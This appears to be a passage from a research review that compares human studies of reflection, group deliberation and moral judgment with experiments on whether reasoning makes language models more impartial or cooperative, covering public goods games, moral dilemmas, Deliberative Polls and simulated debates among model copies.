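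Reasoning models that contribute nothing in public goods games may be repeating a textbook answer. Economics textbooks often discuss these games, and the standard solution is to contribute nothing. On the performing view, a model that recognises the game could give this answer for the same reason that it gives the egalitarian answer about nationalities, which is that a well-informed examiner expects it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) offers some support. Its agents could help one another without losing anything, in a setting without money or markets, yet o3 and GPT-5 Mini began to talk about trades, and o3 used words such as "leverage" and "negotiate" 373 times. Self-interest alone gives an agent no reason to withhold such help, but a habit of treating every such task as a negotiation would.

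The last round of a game is the best place to look for real concern, because the partner has no later chance to return the favour. In the last round of de Melo and colleagues' game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated with generous partners and GPT-5.2 never did. Gemini 3 always cooperated with partners who had a good reputation. Affonso found a similar split, with Claude Opus 4.6 cooperating 57% of the time in the last round and Gemini 3 Pro never cooperating. All these models wrote something before choosing, so reasoning does not lead every model to the selfish answer. Affonso also found that the company that made a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than its reasoning ability was.

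Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated more than any other model in Affonso's study (71.5%), but it reciprocated, as most people do, rather than acting impartially. It cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent had defected. In the standard version of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating raises the players' combined score from 5 to 6 points if the other player cooperates and from 2 to 5 if the other player defects, so a player who gave everyone's points equal weight would cooperate in both cases.

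## Reflection and moral judgment in individual people

Mazeika compared a model's quick and reasoned choices to "system 1" and "system 2" values, drawing on decades of experiments with people. If people become more impartial when they stop to think, it would be less surprising if models did too. But the evidence from people is weaker than the comparison suggests, and much of it measures something other than impartiality.

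### A bat, a ball and a footbridge

The *Cognitive Reflection Test*, which Shane Frederick published in 2005, consists of three short problems. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Many people immediately think of 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs x, the bat costs x + 1.00, so

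x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10

which gives 2x = 0.10 and x = 0.05, or 5 cents. Another problem describes a patch of lily pads that doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days. It covers half the lake after 47 days, though 24 is the tempting answer. The arithmetic is easy, so a wrong answer usually means that the person didn't check the first thing that came to mind.

Joshua Greene's *dual-process* theory explains moral judgments in a similar way. In the footbridge dilemma, most people immediately feel that pushing someone off the bridge is wrong, even to save five others. According to Greene, this judgment comes from a fast emotional reaction, and people need slower, deliberate reasoning to conclude that five deaths are worse than one. Psychologists call refusing to push "deontological", after duty-based theories of morality, and being willing to push "utilitarian".

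We can prove by arithmetic that 10 cents is wrong, but not that it is wrong to refuse to push. De Neys (2020), in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, criticises the habit of assuming that whatever people conclude after deliberation must be correct. It is easy to make the same mistake with models by treating an exchange rate as the true one because the model reasoned before giving it.

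### Puzzles before dilemmas

Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, tried to make people more reflective by having them solve the three problems before judging three moral dilemmas. Other participants solved the problems afterwards. One dilemma was the footbridge. In another, a submarine captain can save the crew only by shooting a dying sailor. In the third, a mother must smother her crying baby to keep soldiers from finding a group of villagers. Participants rated each killing from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

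Those who solved the problems first gave an average rating of 3.77, compared with 3.25 for the others. The difference was 0.43 standard deviations, usually considered a small to medium effect, and was only just significant (p = 0.05).

Later attempts to replicate this result mostly failed. *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)* (Pereira, 2024) describes two of them, by Attie and Knobe in 2017 and Fereday in 2019, and adds a third that used less familiar puzzles.

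| | People | Puzzles first | Dilemmas first | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paxton and colleagues | 92 | 3.77 | 3.25 | 0.43 |
| Attie and Knobe | about 300 | 3.19 | 2.99 | 0.13 |
| Fereday | 82 | 3.54 | 3.66 | −0.08 |
| Pereira | 160 | 2.74 | 2.96 | −0.18 |

None of the three later differences was significant, and their average, weighted by sample size, is about 0.01. Pereira did find that, among people who did the puzzles first, those who solved more gave more utilitarian ratings. But that correlation was no longer significant when Pereira excluded one participant, who had finished the survey in 95 seconds with a perfect score.

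One possible reason for the failures is that solving a few puzzles doesn't make people think harder about whatever comes next. If so, these experiments provide little evidence about what reflection does.

### Two reasons to accept a sacrifice

Researchers have found a more reliable link by comparing people who differ in how they usually think. *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures* (Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2020) reports eight such studies. The listed samples add up to 3,411 people, but the text gives a total of 4,204.

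A person might agree to push someone off the bridge after weighing five lives against one, or because pushing people doesn't bother them much. To separate these reasons, Patil and colleagues used pairs of dilemmas in five of the studies. In one pair, scientists harm animals either to find a life-saving drug or to make a skin cream. If R is how often a person rejects the harm, then

U = R(harm for a small benefit) − R(harm for a large benefit)

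D = R(harm for a large benefit) / (1 − U)

U measures how much the person's answers depend on the benefits, and D how strongly the person avoids harm when the benefits don't decide the matter. With invented numbers, two people who accept half of the sacrifices for a large benefit can look very different:

| | Rejects harm for a small benefit | Rejects harm for a large benefit | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
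| Asha | 90% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Ben | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |

Asha considers how much good the harm would do, while Ben accepts the harm half the time regardless. They would get the same score in a study that used only conventional dilemmas.

The first two studies used only conventional dilemmas, and their combined result was inconclusive. The data were about 2.5 times as likely if reasoning and utilitarian answers were unrelated as if they were related. In the five studies with paired dilemmas, which had 2,125 participants, people who reasoned better or more willingly had higher U scores on average but did not have lower D scores. The measures of reasoning included the Cognitive Reflection Test, questionnaires, and a game that tests whether players plan ahead or repeat whatever last brought a reward. Only some of these measures showed a significant link with U. In the remaining study,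 of 50 people, those who gave more utilitarian answers had a thicker cortex in a region at the front of the brain that is important for planning.

These results make it less likely that reflective people accept sacrifices out of coldness. However, all eight studies are correlational, so they can't show that thinking longer would change a particular person's answer.

It is also unclear which part of "reflection" matters. Baron, Scott and colleagues (2015), in *Why does the Cognitive Reflection Test (sometimes) predict utilitarian moral judgment*, found that problems without a tempting wrong answer predicted utilitarian judgments just as well as the usual kind. If so, resisting a first impulse may have little to do with the link. Nick Byrd and Paul Conway reported in 2019 that success on arithmetic problems, such as the bat and ball, predicted only utilitarian tendencies, while success on logical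 problems predicted both utilitarian and deontological ones. A typical logical problem asks whether it follows, from the premises that all living things need water and that roses need water, that roses are living things. (It doesn't, although the conclusion is true.)

Someone who is good at arithmetic may simply be more inclined to count lives. The kind of reflection could matter for models too, since starting a reasoning trace by subtracting nine lives from ten is different from checking whether two principles conflict.

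### Harm is not beneficence

These dilemmas measure instrumental harm, so even a firm link between reflection and utilitarian answers to them would not show that reflection makes people impartial. When Kahane and colleagues developed the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale in 2018, they found that people's scores for instrumental harm and impartial beneficence were independent. People who had more empathic concern, or who identified more strongly with all humanity, scored higher on beneficence and lower on harm. Willingness to harm was associated with mild psychopathic traits, and beneficence was associated with religiosity.

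*Priming intuition disfavors instrumental harm but not impartial beneficence* (Capraro, Everett and Earp, 2019) tested whether reflection affects the two differently. The participants were 970 Americans recruited online. Before completing the scale, half of them read that emotion or intuition leads to good decisions and that they should rely on it when answering. The others read the same about reason. The table shows average agreement on the seven-point scale.

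| | People | Harm: intuition → reason | Beneficence: intuition → reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 263 | 3.54 → 4.27 | 4.14 → 4.02 |
| Study 2 | 246 | 4.00 → 4.45 | 4.23 → 4.36 |
| Study 3 | 461 | 3.82 → 4.28 | 4.29 → 4.28 |

In all three studies, participants told to rely on reason endorsed instrumental harm more than the other group did, by about 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations. The two groups hardly differed in their endorsement of beneficence. The difference between the two effects was clear in Studies 1 and 3 but just missed significance in Study 2 (p = 0.076).

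Capraro and colleagues acknowledge that participants could easily guess what they were supposed to do. Someone told to "rely on reason" might give the answers a coldly rational person would give, which is close to the performing view of models. The experiments also had no group without instructions, so they can't show whether intuition lowered support for harm or reason raised it. The results for beneficence are mixed, since in some later experiments instructions to rely on reason also increased support for sacrificing oneself to save more people.

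Other evidence suggests that reflective people demand less of others. *Intellectually Rigorous but Morally Tolerant* (Gouiran and Cova, 2024) reviews studies in which people with high reflection scores were more likely to call a sacrifice permissible, but no more likely to call it required. In one set of studies, they were also less likely to condemn someone who keeps a fortune instead of giving most of it to charity. A person who put everyone's welfare first would presumably condemn this more, so the pattern looks more like tolerance than impartial beneficence.

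Gouiran and Cova asked people to judge short stories about minor wrongs with no excuse or complication. In two studies with 455 and 428 participants, more reflective people judged these wrongs more leniently, and this leniency helped explain their utilitarian answers. If something similar happens in models, reasoning could look more utilitarian when the question is whether an act is *acceptable* than when it is what one *should* do.

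None of these studies varied people's nationality or race, so they provide no evidence about equal treatment. Daniel Gilbert and Gregory Hixon (1991) ran a more relevant experiment on ethnic stereotyping. They kept some participants busy with a memory task, which leaves less capacity for deliberate thought. Busy participants were less likely to think of an ethnic stereotype, but once they had thought of one, they were more likely to apply it. So distraction could increase or reduce stereotyping, depending on when it came.

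### The first answer and the second

In 2019, Bence Bago and Wim De Neys used the *two-response method* to test whether people change their moral judgments when they have time to deliberate. Participants first judged a dilemma before a deadline while remembering a pattern of dots, so that they had little chance to deliberate. They then saw the same dilemma again and could take as long as they liked. Because each person answers twice, the method shows who changed their mind, which can't be learned by comparing one group that answers quickly with another that answers slowly.

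On Greene's account, most people who end with the utilitarian answer should begin with the deontological one and correct it. Bago and De Neys found the opposite. Most people who gave the utilitarian answer after thinking had already given it under pressure. Invented figures for 100 people show what such a result looks like:

| | Finally accept the sacrifice | Finally reject it |
|---|---|---|
| First accept it | 60 | 8 |
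| First reject it | 10 | 22 |

Of the 70 people who accepted the sacrifice in the end, 60 (86%) had also accepted it at first. But 68 of all 100 people accepted it at first, so we would expect about 68% even if people's final answers were unrelated to their first ones. Only the difference between 86% and 68% is evidence that the two answers are related.

Bago, Bonnefon and De Neys, in *Intuition Rather Than Deliberation Determines Selfish and Prosocial Choices*, used the method in seven studies of economic games, with similar results. Whether players' final choice was selfish or generous, they had usually made the same choice earlier under pressure. De Neys (2022), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, argues more generally that there is no solid reason to think intuition can't produce a particular kind of answer.

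These findings suggest that people often hold the judgment before they deliberate, as the revealing view requires, but that they can usually express it in a quick answer, which leaves reflection little to reveal. If models work the same way, we can't assume that a model that gives an unequal quick answer already holds an equal valuation. A value that appears only after reasoning would be the exception and would need its own explanation.

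The method is easy to adapt to models. A researcher can ask the same question with reasoning off and then, in a new conversation, with reasoning on. The new conversation prevents the model from repeating its first answer just to be consistent, as people might. The researcher can also ask each question many times and estimate the probability of each answer, to avoid mistaking random variation for a change of mind.

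Some of the results described earlier allow a rough comparison. In Madur's study, reasoning changed only 1% to 9% of models' moral verdicts. In choices between lives, the models tested by Blandfort and colleagues saved the larger group in 82% of cases without reasoning and 97% with it. So out of every 100 choices, the models must have saved the larger group without reasoning in at least 79 of the 97 where they saved it with reasoning, or 81%. We would expect 82% even if the quick and reasoned answers were unrelated, so the averages can't show whether one predicted the other. To show that, researchers would need to publish the answers question by question, as Pan and colleagues did for their predictions about individuals.

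### Time to think about oneself

Participants have nothing to gain in the dilemmas. When their own money is involved, more time to decide may make people less generous. In a four-person public goods game reported in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (David Rand, Greene and Martin Nowak, 2012), people who had to decide within 10 seconds contributed more than people who had to wait at least that long. The title of Li and Shirado's paper about GPT-4o alludes to this study.

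A replication in 21 laboratories, published in 2017, found that the effect probably arose because Rand and colleagues had excluded anyone who broke the time limit. In the replication, about 66% of those under time pressure missed the deadline. The time-pressure group contributed 10.4 percentage points more than the other group when the analysis included only people who kept to the limits, but 0.4 points less when it included everyone.

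Leaving people out could create a difference between groups even if time pressure changes nobody's contribution. Suppose half of the participants read quickly and always contribute 60% of their money, while the others read slowly and always contribute 40%. The group under time pressure and the group without it should both average 50%. But if researchers drop everyone who misses the deadline, only quick readers remain in the time-pressure group, and its average becomes 60%.

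Capraro (2019), in *The dual-process approach to human sociality*, describes further problems with deadlines. Participants can start thinking while they read the instructions, before the clock starts, and 10 seconds may be long enough to deliberate. Some studies have tried to avoid the problems with deadlines. In 2017 Jim Everett and colleagues had people practise deciding quickly, so that few would miss the deadline, and still found that deliberation reduced cooperation, even with members of a competing group. The question remains open, but there is little evidence that more time makes people more generous.

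Capraro proposes an explanation for why reflection might make people less impartial. In daily life, people usually meet the same colleagues and neighbours again, so they benefit from a reputation for helping. Their quick choices follow habits learned in those circumstances. With time to think, they notice that an experimental game is anonymous and happens only once, and they move towards the choice that earns the most under its rules. In a one-round public goods game, that choice is to contribute nothing. GPT-4o may have done something similar when it worked through the game in 15 steps, although it had not earned a reputation and had no use for the money.

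Time to think can also make people less honest. In a 2017 experiment, Capraro found that people were more honest under time pressure in a game where they could profit by deceiving another player. But in a 2019 review of many experiments, Nils Köbis and colleagues found that relying on intuition made people lie more when the lie hurt no particular person, and made no clear difference when it hurt a specific person. Extra time therefore has no single effect on people's honesty, while reasoning seems more often to increase honesty in models.

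### Thinking from behind a veil

Reasoning behind a *veil of ignorance* is one kind of thinking that has fairly consistently moved people towards the greater good. It means asking what you would want if you didn't know which of the affected people you were going to be. In 2019 Karen Huang, Greene and Max Bazerman tested it in seven experiments with 6,261 participants.

In the footbridge dilemma, for instance, participants first imagined having an equal chance of being any of the six people whose lives are at stake. If the decision-maker pushes, five of the six live, so each participant's imagined chance of surviving is 5/6 (83%). Otherwise it is 1/6 (17%). Participants then judged the ordinary version of the dilemma, and more of them approved of pushing than in a group that had not done this exercise first.

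The exercise had similar effects in a medical dilemma, a policy question about self-driving cars, and a real decision about which of two charities should receive a donation. The charity decision is the most relevant to impartial beneficence because it involved helping more people without harming anyone. Huang and colleagues also tested simpler explanations and found that neither thinking about probabilities nor merely imagining other people's perspectives accounted for the effect.

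The veil of ignorance would rule out much of how models have chosen between lives. Suppose a model could save either 10 Americans or 9 Nigerians. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 19 would have a 53% chance of surviving if the model saved the Americans and a 47% chance if it saved the Nigerians. By this reasoning, saving the Nigerians to avoid seeming biased would be the wrong choice. With 10 people on each side, the chance would be 50% either way, so the veil would give no reason to favour one country.

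The veil leads to impartial answers because it requires people to ignore who they are. This makes it a good tool for someone who already wants to be impartial, but a poor test of whether reflection in general leads there. Even the rule about equal chances matters. Rawls, who made the veil famous, thought that people behind it should not assume they were equally likely to be anyone, and that they would therefore protect the worst-off instead of maximising the total. The economist John Harsanyi did assume equal chances. A person's expected welfare is then

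(1/n) × (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)

where n is the number of people and u is each person's welfare, so the best choice for that person is the one with the highest total. Huang and colleagues used Harsanyi's version. In other words, the instructions already contained much of the path to the utilitarian answer.

### What people think about, and for how long

These experiments suggest that what people think about matters more than how long they think. In their second experiment, Paxton and colleagues asked people to judge consensual incest between adult siblings, which most people condemn at once, and gave them either a strong or a weak argument in its defence. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one only when people had extra time to consider it, so the time made a difference by letting people take in a good argument.

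Other prompts to reflect have moved people in other directions. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports experiments in which thinking about reasons made people pay more attention to moral rules but not to consequences. *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas* (Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura, 2022) found that utilitarian answers among Japanese students fell from 52.9% when they answered intuitively to 43.7% when they deliberated. The study had only 119 students, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

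Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, distinguish the *breadth* of moral thinking (how many people and interests someone takes into account) from its *depth* (how far someone works through the consequences and conflicts). A school governor may spend a month on a plan for the school's own pupils and never consider the children in the next town, while a governor who shares a grant equally between the two schools may have thought for only a minute. Kanwal and colleagues also argue that someone with limited time must give up some breadth to gain depth. Their model is theoretical and they report no new experiments, but it explains why more reasoning need not mean wider concern.

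Turning reasoning on only means that a model writes something before it answers. The human results suggest that researchers should also vary what it writes about. They could tell the model to reason from behind a veil of ignorance in one prompt, to reason about loyalty to its own country in another, and to restate the options at the same length in a third. If all three prompts moved exchange rates towards 1, reasoning itself would probably be responsible. If only the veil prompt did, the impartiality would come mainly from the prompt.

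### Where the comparison with models breaks down

Turning off a model's reasoning is quite different from rushing a person. A rushed person may panic, misread the question or fall back on a habit, and would probably answer differently with a few more seconds. A model is not under time pressure, and it may do a good deal of useful processing before its first word. A large model's answer without reasoning could therefore be more considered than a rushed person's answer, or different in kind.

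Models also have no money or family to lose. Much of the human research on generosity is about whether deliberation strengthens or weakens self-interest, so it may not apply to them. Greene's theory depends on an emotional aversion to harming someone with one's own hands, which he supposes acts faster in people than weighing the outcomes does. A model may have learned to write as though it had that aversion, but we can't assume the same difference in speed.

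Models have almost certainly been trained on descriptions of these experiments, and this is the hardest problem to fix. Even in Pereira's study, which used new puzzles to avoid familiarity, 63% of participants said they were at least somewhat familiar with them. A language model's training data probably includes the bat-and-ball puzzle and the footbridge dilemma many times, along with the standard answers and commentary. The model may say "5 cents" immediately from memory, without checking anything. When it reasons about the footbridge, it may reproduce a psychology textbook's account of what a reflective person concludes. Researchers can write new puzzles and disguise familiar dilemmas, but it is much harder to hide the general idea that careful thinkers count lives and ignore nationality.

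## Group deliberation among people and among models

The participants in those experiments thought alone, usually for a few minutes. Outside the laboratory, people often reconsider an issue by reading about it and arguing with people who disagree. Since the 1990s, political scientists have surveyed people before and after organised discussions of this kind. If discussion makes people more impartial, generating opposing arguments in a chain of thought might do the same for a model.

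### How a Deliberative Poll works

In a *Deliberative Poll*, organisers draw a random sample of the public and survey its opinions. They then invite the same people to an event, typically a weekend long, and pay them for their time. Everyone receives briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal. Organisers assign participants at random to small groups with a trained moderator, and the groups prepare questions for panels of competing experts and politicians. Nobody has to vote or agree on anything. At the end, each participant privately answers the original questions again. The political scientist James Fishkin devised the method, and according to *DeliberationBench* (2026), the Stanford laboratory that developed it has run more than 150 polls.

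Fishkin wrote in 1995 that an ordinary poll records what people think even if they have hardly thought about the issue. A Deliberative Poll is meant to estimate what they would think if they had a proper chance to learn about it and weigh it up. This idea is close to the revealing view of reasoning, because it assumes that people already have values and interests, and that good information and discussion help them see which policies serve those values. For example, a voter who cares about poor pensioners may oppose a heating subsidy until she learns that it would go to them.

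Nobody can observe the opinion a person would hold with unlimited information, so a poll can show that opinions changed but not whether they moved closer to that ideal. Polls also provide only indirect evidence about impartiality, because they are usually about matters such as energy or health insurance and never about whose life to save.

### Movement towards outsiders and the common good

*Is Deliberation Neutral?* (Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger, 2010) provides the broadest evidence. It examines 65 survey statements on which opinion had changed significantly in earlier polls, including some in the United States, Britain, Australia and Denmark. Coders who did not know the hypotheses scored each statement on five scales. The study then compared these scores with the change in support for each statement, so a rise from 36% to 51% counted as +15. A positive correlation means that participants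 tended to move towards statements expressing the value measured by that scale.

| Value | What a high score means | Correlation with change |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmopolitanism | Looks beyond national borders and favours cooperation | 0.21 |
| Egalitarianism | Favours equality over hierarchy | 0.17 |
| Collectivism | Favours the community over the individual | 0.11 |
| Liberalism | Liberal rather than conservative | 0.02 |
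| Sustainability | Protects the welfare of future generations | −0.13 |

Cosmopolitanism, the value closest to equal treatment of nationalities, has the strongest link, but its correlation of 0.21 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in how much opinions changed. It was significant on a one-tailed test (p = 0.04), which looks for an effect in only one direction. The results for egalitarianism and collectivism are weaker still, with Gastil and colleagues reporting p = 0.09 for both. But with 65 statements, collectivism's correlation of 0.11 should give a one-tailed p of about 0.19, so one of its figures is probably wrong. Support for protecting future generations didn't grow, though we might expect it to if discussion widened people's concern in general.

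The sample included only statements on which opinion had changed significantly, because the polls' organisers had not published the others. The result therefore shows which way opinion moved when it changed, but not how often it changed. For every cosmopolitan statement that gained support, there might have been a hundred on which opinion did not change significantly.

When Gastil and colleagues later divided the statements by type, the links were much stronger among the 25 that made factual claims, at 0.43 for cosmopolitanism and 0.53 for collectivism. One such claim was that more free trade means more jobs, because "we can sell more goods abroad". Someone could come to agree with this purely out of concern for jobs at home. So part of the apparent movement towards cosmopolitan values may be a change in factual beliefs.

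Wang, Fishkin and Luskin (2020), in *Does Deliberation Increase Public‐Spiritedness?*, looked for something closer to impartial beneficence, using polls on energy in the service areas of seven Texas utilities. By the end of the weekend, participants were more willing to pay for renewable energy, for conservation, and for making sure everyone's basic needs were met. Wang and colleagues interpret this as greater public spirit, meaning support for policies that benefit the community even at some cost to oneself.

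Information alone could produce the same answers. Suppose a customer agrees to pay an extra amount c when

b + w·B > c

where b is the customer's own benefit, B is the benefit to everyone else, and w is the weight the customer gives to other people. With invented numbers, let c be $5 a month, b be $1 and w be 0.1. A customer who thinks that B is $20 values the scheme at 1 + 2 = $3 and refuses. If an expert persuades the customer that B is really $60, the value becomes 1 + 6 = $7 and the customer agrees to pay. The customer has become more generous in the survey but cares about other people exactly as much as before. To detect a change in w, researchers would need to ask separately what people believe about the costs and benefits. Even a real increase in w would show greater concern for other Texans, which is some way from caring equally about strangers abroad.

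### What changes people's minds

A weekend like this combines reading, listening to experts and talking to strangers. J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States* describes how Cynthia Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues separated some of these influences in a poll of 133 participants near New Haven, Connecticut. Everyone received briefing materials on two topics, the level of service at a local airport and whether towns should share the property tax revenue from new commercial developments. On the Saturday, the researchers randomly chose which topic each group would discuss first, and they surveyed everyone after the first session.

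At that point, half the groups had discussed only revenue sharing and half only the airport, so each half served as a control group for the other. The first half had changed their views on revenue sharing dramatically, while the second half had not changed theirs at all. Since both halves had accepted the invitation, received the briefing and chatted with other participants, the formal session must have caused most of the change. But the session included both small groups and expert panels, and the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

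Discussing the airport changed opinions less than discussing revenue sharing did. The main local newspaper had published 74 articles about the airport in the previous year but had mentioned revenue sharing only seven times, so participants had probably already heard most of the arguments about the airport. This suggests that discussion changes opinions most when it raises points people haven't yet considered. Reasoning may likewise have less effect on a model's answer to a familiar question, such as whether all lives are equal.

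Preparation may matter more in citizens' juries, another kind of organised discussion. In a 2003 case study of one jury, Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer found that jurors' attitudes changed most before they began to deliberate together, but the study had no control group.

In *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*, Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues compared discussion with solitary thought. They recruited 402 constituents of two US senators to consider immigration reform. Some discussed it online in small groups for up to an hour. Others worked alone through a questionnaire that presented the same videos and trade-offs and made them wait before moving on. A control group had access to the same materials but could skip them.

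Across 41 questions, discussion raised scores by 5.8 percentage points compared with the control group, and deliberating alone raised them by 3.3 points, more than half as much. On a factual quiz, people who deliberated alone did slightly better than those who talked, but the difference was not significant.

The solitary condition is the closest human equivalent to switching on a model's reasoning, but the scores measured satisfaction with the session, knowledge, emotions, trust in government and whether people felt they had changed their minds, not whether they became fairer to immigrants. Minozzi and colleagues also pushed the solitary group to watch material that the control group could skip, so part of the 3.3 points may come from the information in it.

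*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) examined what people said in 116 online discussion groups with 617 participants. A language model coded 6,232 statements for the position they supported, how well the speaker justified it, and whether the argument was new to the group. Groups tended to move towards positions that speakers had supported. The link was stronger when speakers gave good reasons and examples, but no stronger when their arguments were new. This is weak evidence that reasoning alone could have a similar effect, since a chain of thought consists largely of reasons. It is weak partly because participants had received briefing materials beforehand, so an argument that was new to the discussion may not have been new to them. The study is also observational, and groups already inclined to change their minds may have produced better reasons for doing so.

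### When discussion makes groups more extreme

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that discussion can move a group further in the direction it already favoured, an effect called *group polarisation*. Suppose six neighbours are all mildly opposed to housing refugees in their town, and each knows a different argument against it. After talking, all of them have heard six arguments. They also want one another's approval, so nobody wants to defend the refugees. All six might argue sincerely and still become less impartial.

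Defenders of Deliberative Polls reply that the design prevents this. Random selection and assignment put people with different views in the same group, the briefing covers both sides, and nobody has to announce a position or reach a consensus.

The largest test of this reply covers 21 polls with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. The groups discussed 139 issues between them, which gives 2,601 pairs of a group and an issue. With opinions on a scale from 0 to 1, the researchers measured polarisation as

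P = S × (group average after − group average before)

where S is 1 if the group started above the midpoint and −1 if it started below. A group that moves from 0.6 to 0.7 scores 0.1, and one that moves from 0.6 to 0.5 scores −0.1. The average was −0.022, a slight movement towards the middle, and groups became more extreme in only 45% of the pairs. They did become more alike in 60% of the pairs, though usually by very little.

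Groups moved towards the starting position of their male, richer or better-educated members slightly less than half the time. The average person moved by about 0.2 on the scale, so this result was not simply due to opinions staying still.

This is good evidence against routine polarisation, but it doesn't show that participants changed their minds for good reasons. Suppose that slanted briefing materials push every group up by 0.1. Groups that started above the midpoint then score 0.1 and groups that started below it score −0.1, so if there are equal numbers of each, the average is zero. The measure can therefore miss a bias that affects everyone in the same way, and such a bias could produce a general drift towards cosmopolitan answers. Gastil and colleagues suggest, for example, that an event built around equality and the common good may prime participants to favour egalitarian and collectivist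 policies. On the performing view, something similar happens when a question about two nationalities primes a model with a norm of equality.

Goyal and colleagues add a control group to the picture. In two online events, the larger of which covered 32 countries, some people answered both questionnaires without receiving a briefing or taking part in discussions. Their opinions became more alike simply because they answered twice. Among those who deliberated, opinions converged on some questions and spread out on others. Deliberation also changed who agreed with whom. Goyal and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, which is

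τ = (pairs of people still in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

when there are no ties. If three people keep their order from least to most supportive, τ is 1, however far they all move. If one of the three pairs swaps places, τ falls to (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. It was lower with deliberation than without on 97% of questions in one event and 93% in the other. People were doing more than drifting together towards the average.

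Sunstein's objection still holds for groups of like-minded people. Goyal and colleagues cite a review of eighty papers on deliberation and polarisation, in which about half reported that polarisation increased and half that it decreased. The effect seems to depend largely on who takes part.

### Copies of one model

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, published in July 2025, tested groups of copies of the same language model on moral dilemmas. Such groups are about as like-minded as a group can be. The paper follows a 2022 study by Anita Keshmirian, Ophelia Deroy and Bahador Bahrami, *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, in which people judging together accepted more harm for the greater good than people judging alone. Keshmirian also led the study of models.

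The researchers tested GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ. In the solo condition, a model wrote an argument and rated how acceptable an action was, from 1 to 7. In the group condition, two or three copies of the model were told to work towards a consensus, discussed the dilemma for six rounds, and then each rated the action privately.

When the dilemma involved harming someone directly, all six models accepted the harm more readily in groups. On average, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times those in the solo condition. The increase was largest for Gemma 3 and Qwen3. It was significant for GPT-4.1 only in groups of three. Ratings did not change significantly when the harm was indirect, such as by pulling a switch.

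In one published discussion, the two copies' ratings rose without any new information about the situation. In the dilemma, an enemy doctor will kill both of a parent's children in experiments unless the parent hands one over. The copies rated handing over a child 2 and 3 in the first round. They praised each other's analysis, repeated that the parent was acting under coercion, and introduced the idea of "moral resilience". By the sixth round both gave a 6, and one gave a 7 in private.

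The study also used the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which should show whether the groups became more impartial or only more willing to harm. Unfortunately, its text and its figures conflict. The text reports that impartial beneficence rose significantly across the models combined. The table of results by model, labelled as group compared with solo, appears to show the opposite:

| Model | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
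|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | No clear change | 3.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | −1.15 | 1.67 |
| Llama 3.3 | −5.36 | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5 | No clear change | 1.43 |
| Qwen3 | No clear change | No clear change |
| QwQ | −0.77 | 2.61 |

If positive numbers mean higher scores in groups, discussion made five models more willing to harm and three less impartial. If they mean lower scores, three models became more impartial, but five became less willing to harm, which fits badly with their answers to the dilemmas. The signs are unreliable elsewhere too, since the paper describes both 0.427 for GPT-4.1 and −0.363 for QwQ as increases in utilitarian judgment. Until someone reanalyses the data, the study is good evidence that groups of models accept more direct harm, but very little evidence about impartiality.

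Human groups may become more utilitarian for a different reason. The paper cites a 2025 study by Marta Rokosz and colleagues that separated sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral rules and a general preference for doing nothing. Only sensitivity to consequences was higher in human groups. The pattern varied among the models; GPT-4.1, for example, became more willing to break a rule when doing so had the best consequences.

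Models also wrote more in the group condition than in the solo one. Each copy in a group wrote six contributions before its final rating, while a model on its own wrote a single argument. The extra writing could therefore have raised the ratings without any influence from the other copies.

### Debating without listening

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) compared group debate with writing alone in six models, including GPT-6-sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, all with built-in reasoning off. They gave copies of each model the profiles of invented Korean citizens and put them in groups of six to debate policy for three rounds. Between 35% and 50% of GPT-6-sol's citizens changed sides during these debates. In a second condition, each citizen wrote the same number of contributions but saw only its own.

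The groups ended up in nearly the same place whether or not the models read what the others wrote. In five of the six models, the average difference was less than half the smallest change a single group could show. Asking the question again with no writing in between left the groups close to their even starting split, so the shift seems to have come mostly from the models' own writing.

Jang and colleagues then repeated a 2017 Deliberative Poll in which South Koreans considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. They built 498 simulated participants per model from the records of real respondents. The table shows the percentage in favour of resuming, among those who chose a side, for the real panel and for the two models whose initial support was furthest above the panel's.

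| | Before information | After information | After discussion | After writing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

Discussion hardly changed the real panel's overall result, while all six models finished with a majority for stopping construction. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the models read only short summaries, whereas the panel spent three days with experts and moderators.

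In another test, Jang and colleagues showed the simulated participants an argument against their own position and changed only its stated source. When the argument was labeled as the participant's own previous contribution, 81% to 93% switched sides. When it was labeled as another participant's, fewer switched than when it had no label. If a model follows almost anything it takes to be its own earlier text, a chain of thought could move it far from its first answer whether or not the reasons are good. But the experiment can't rule out that the models treated the label as an instruction about which side to take.

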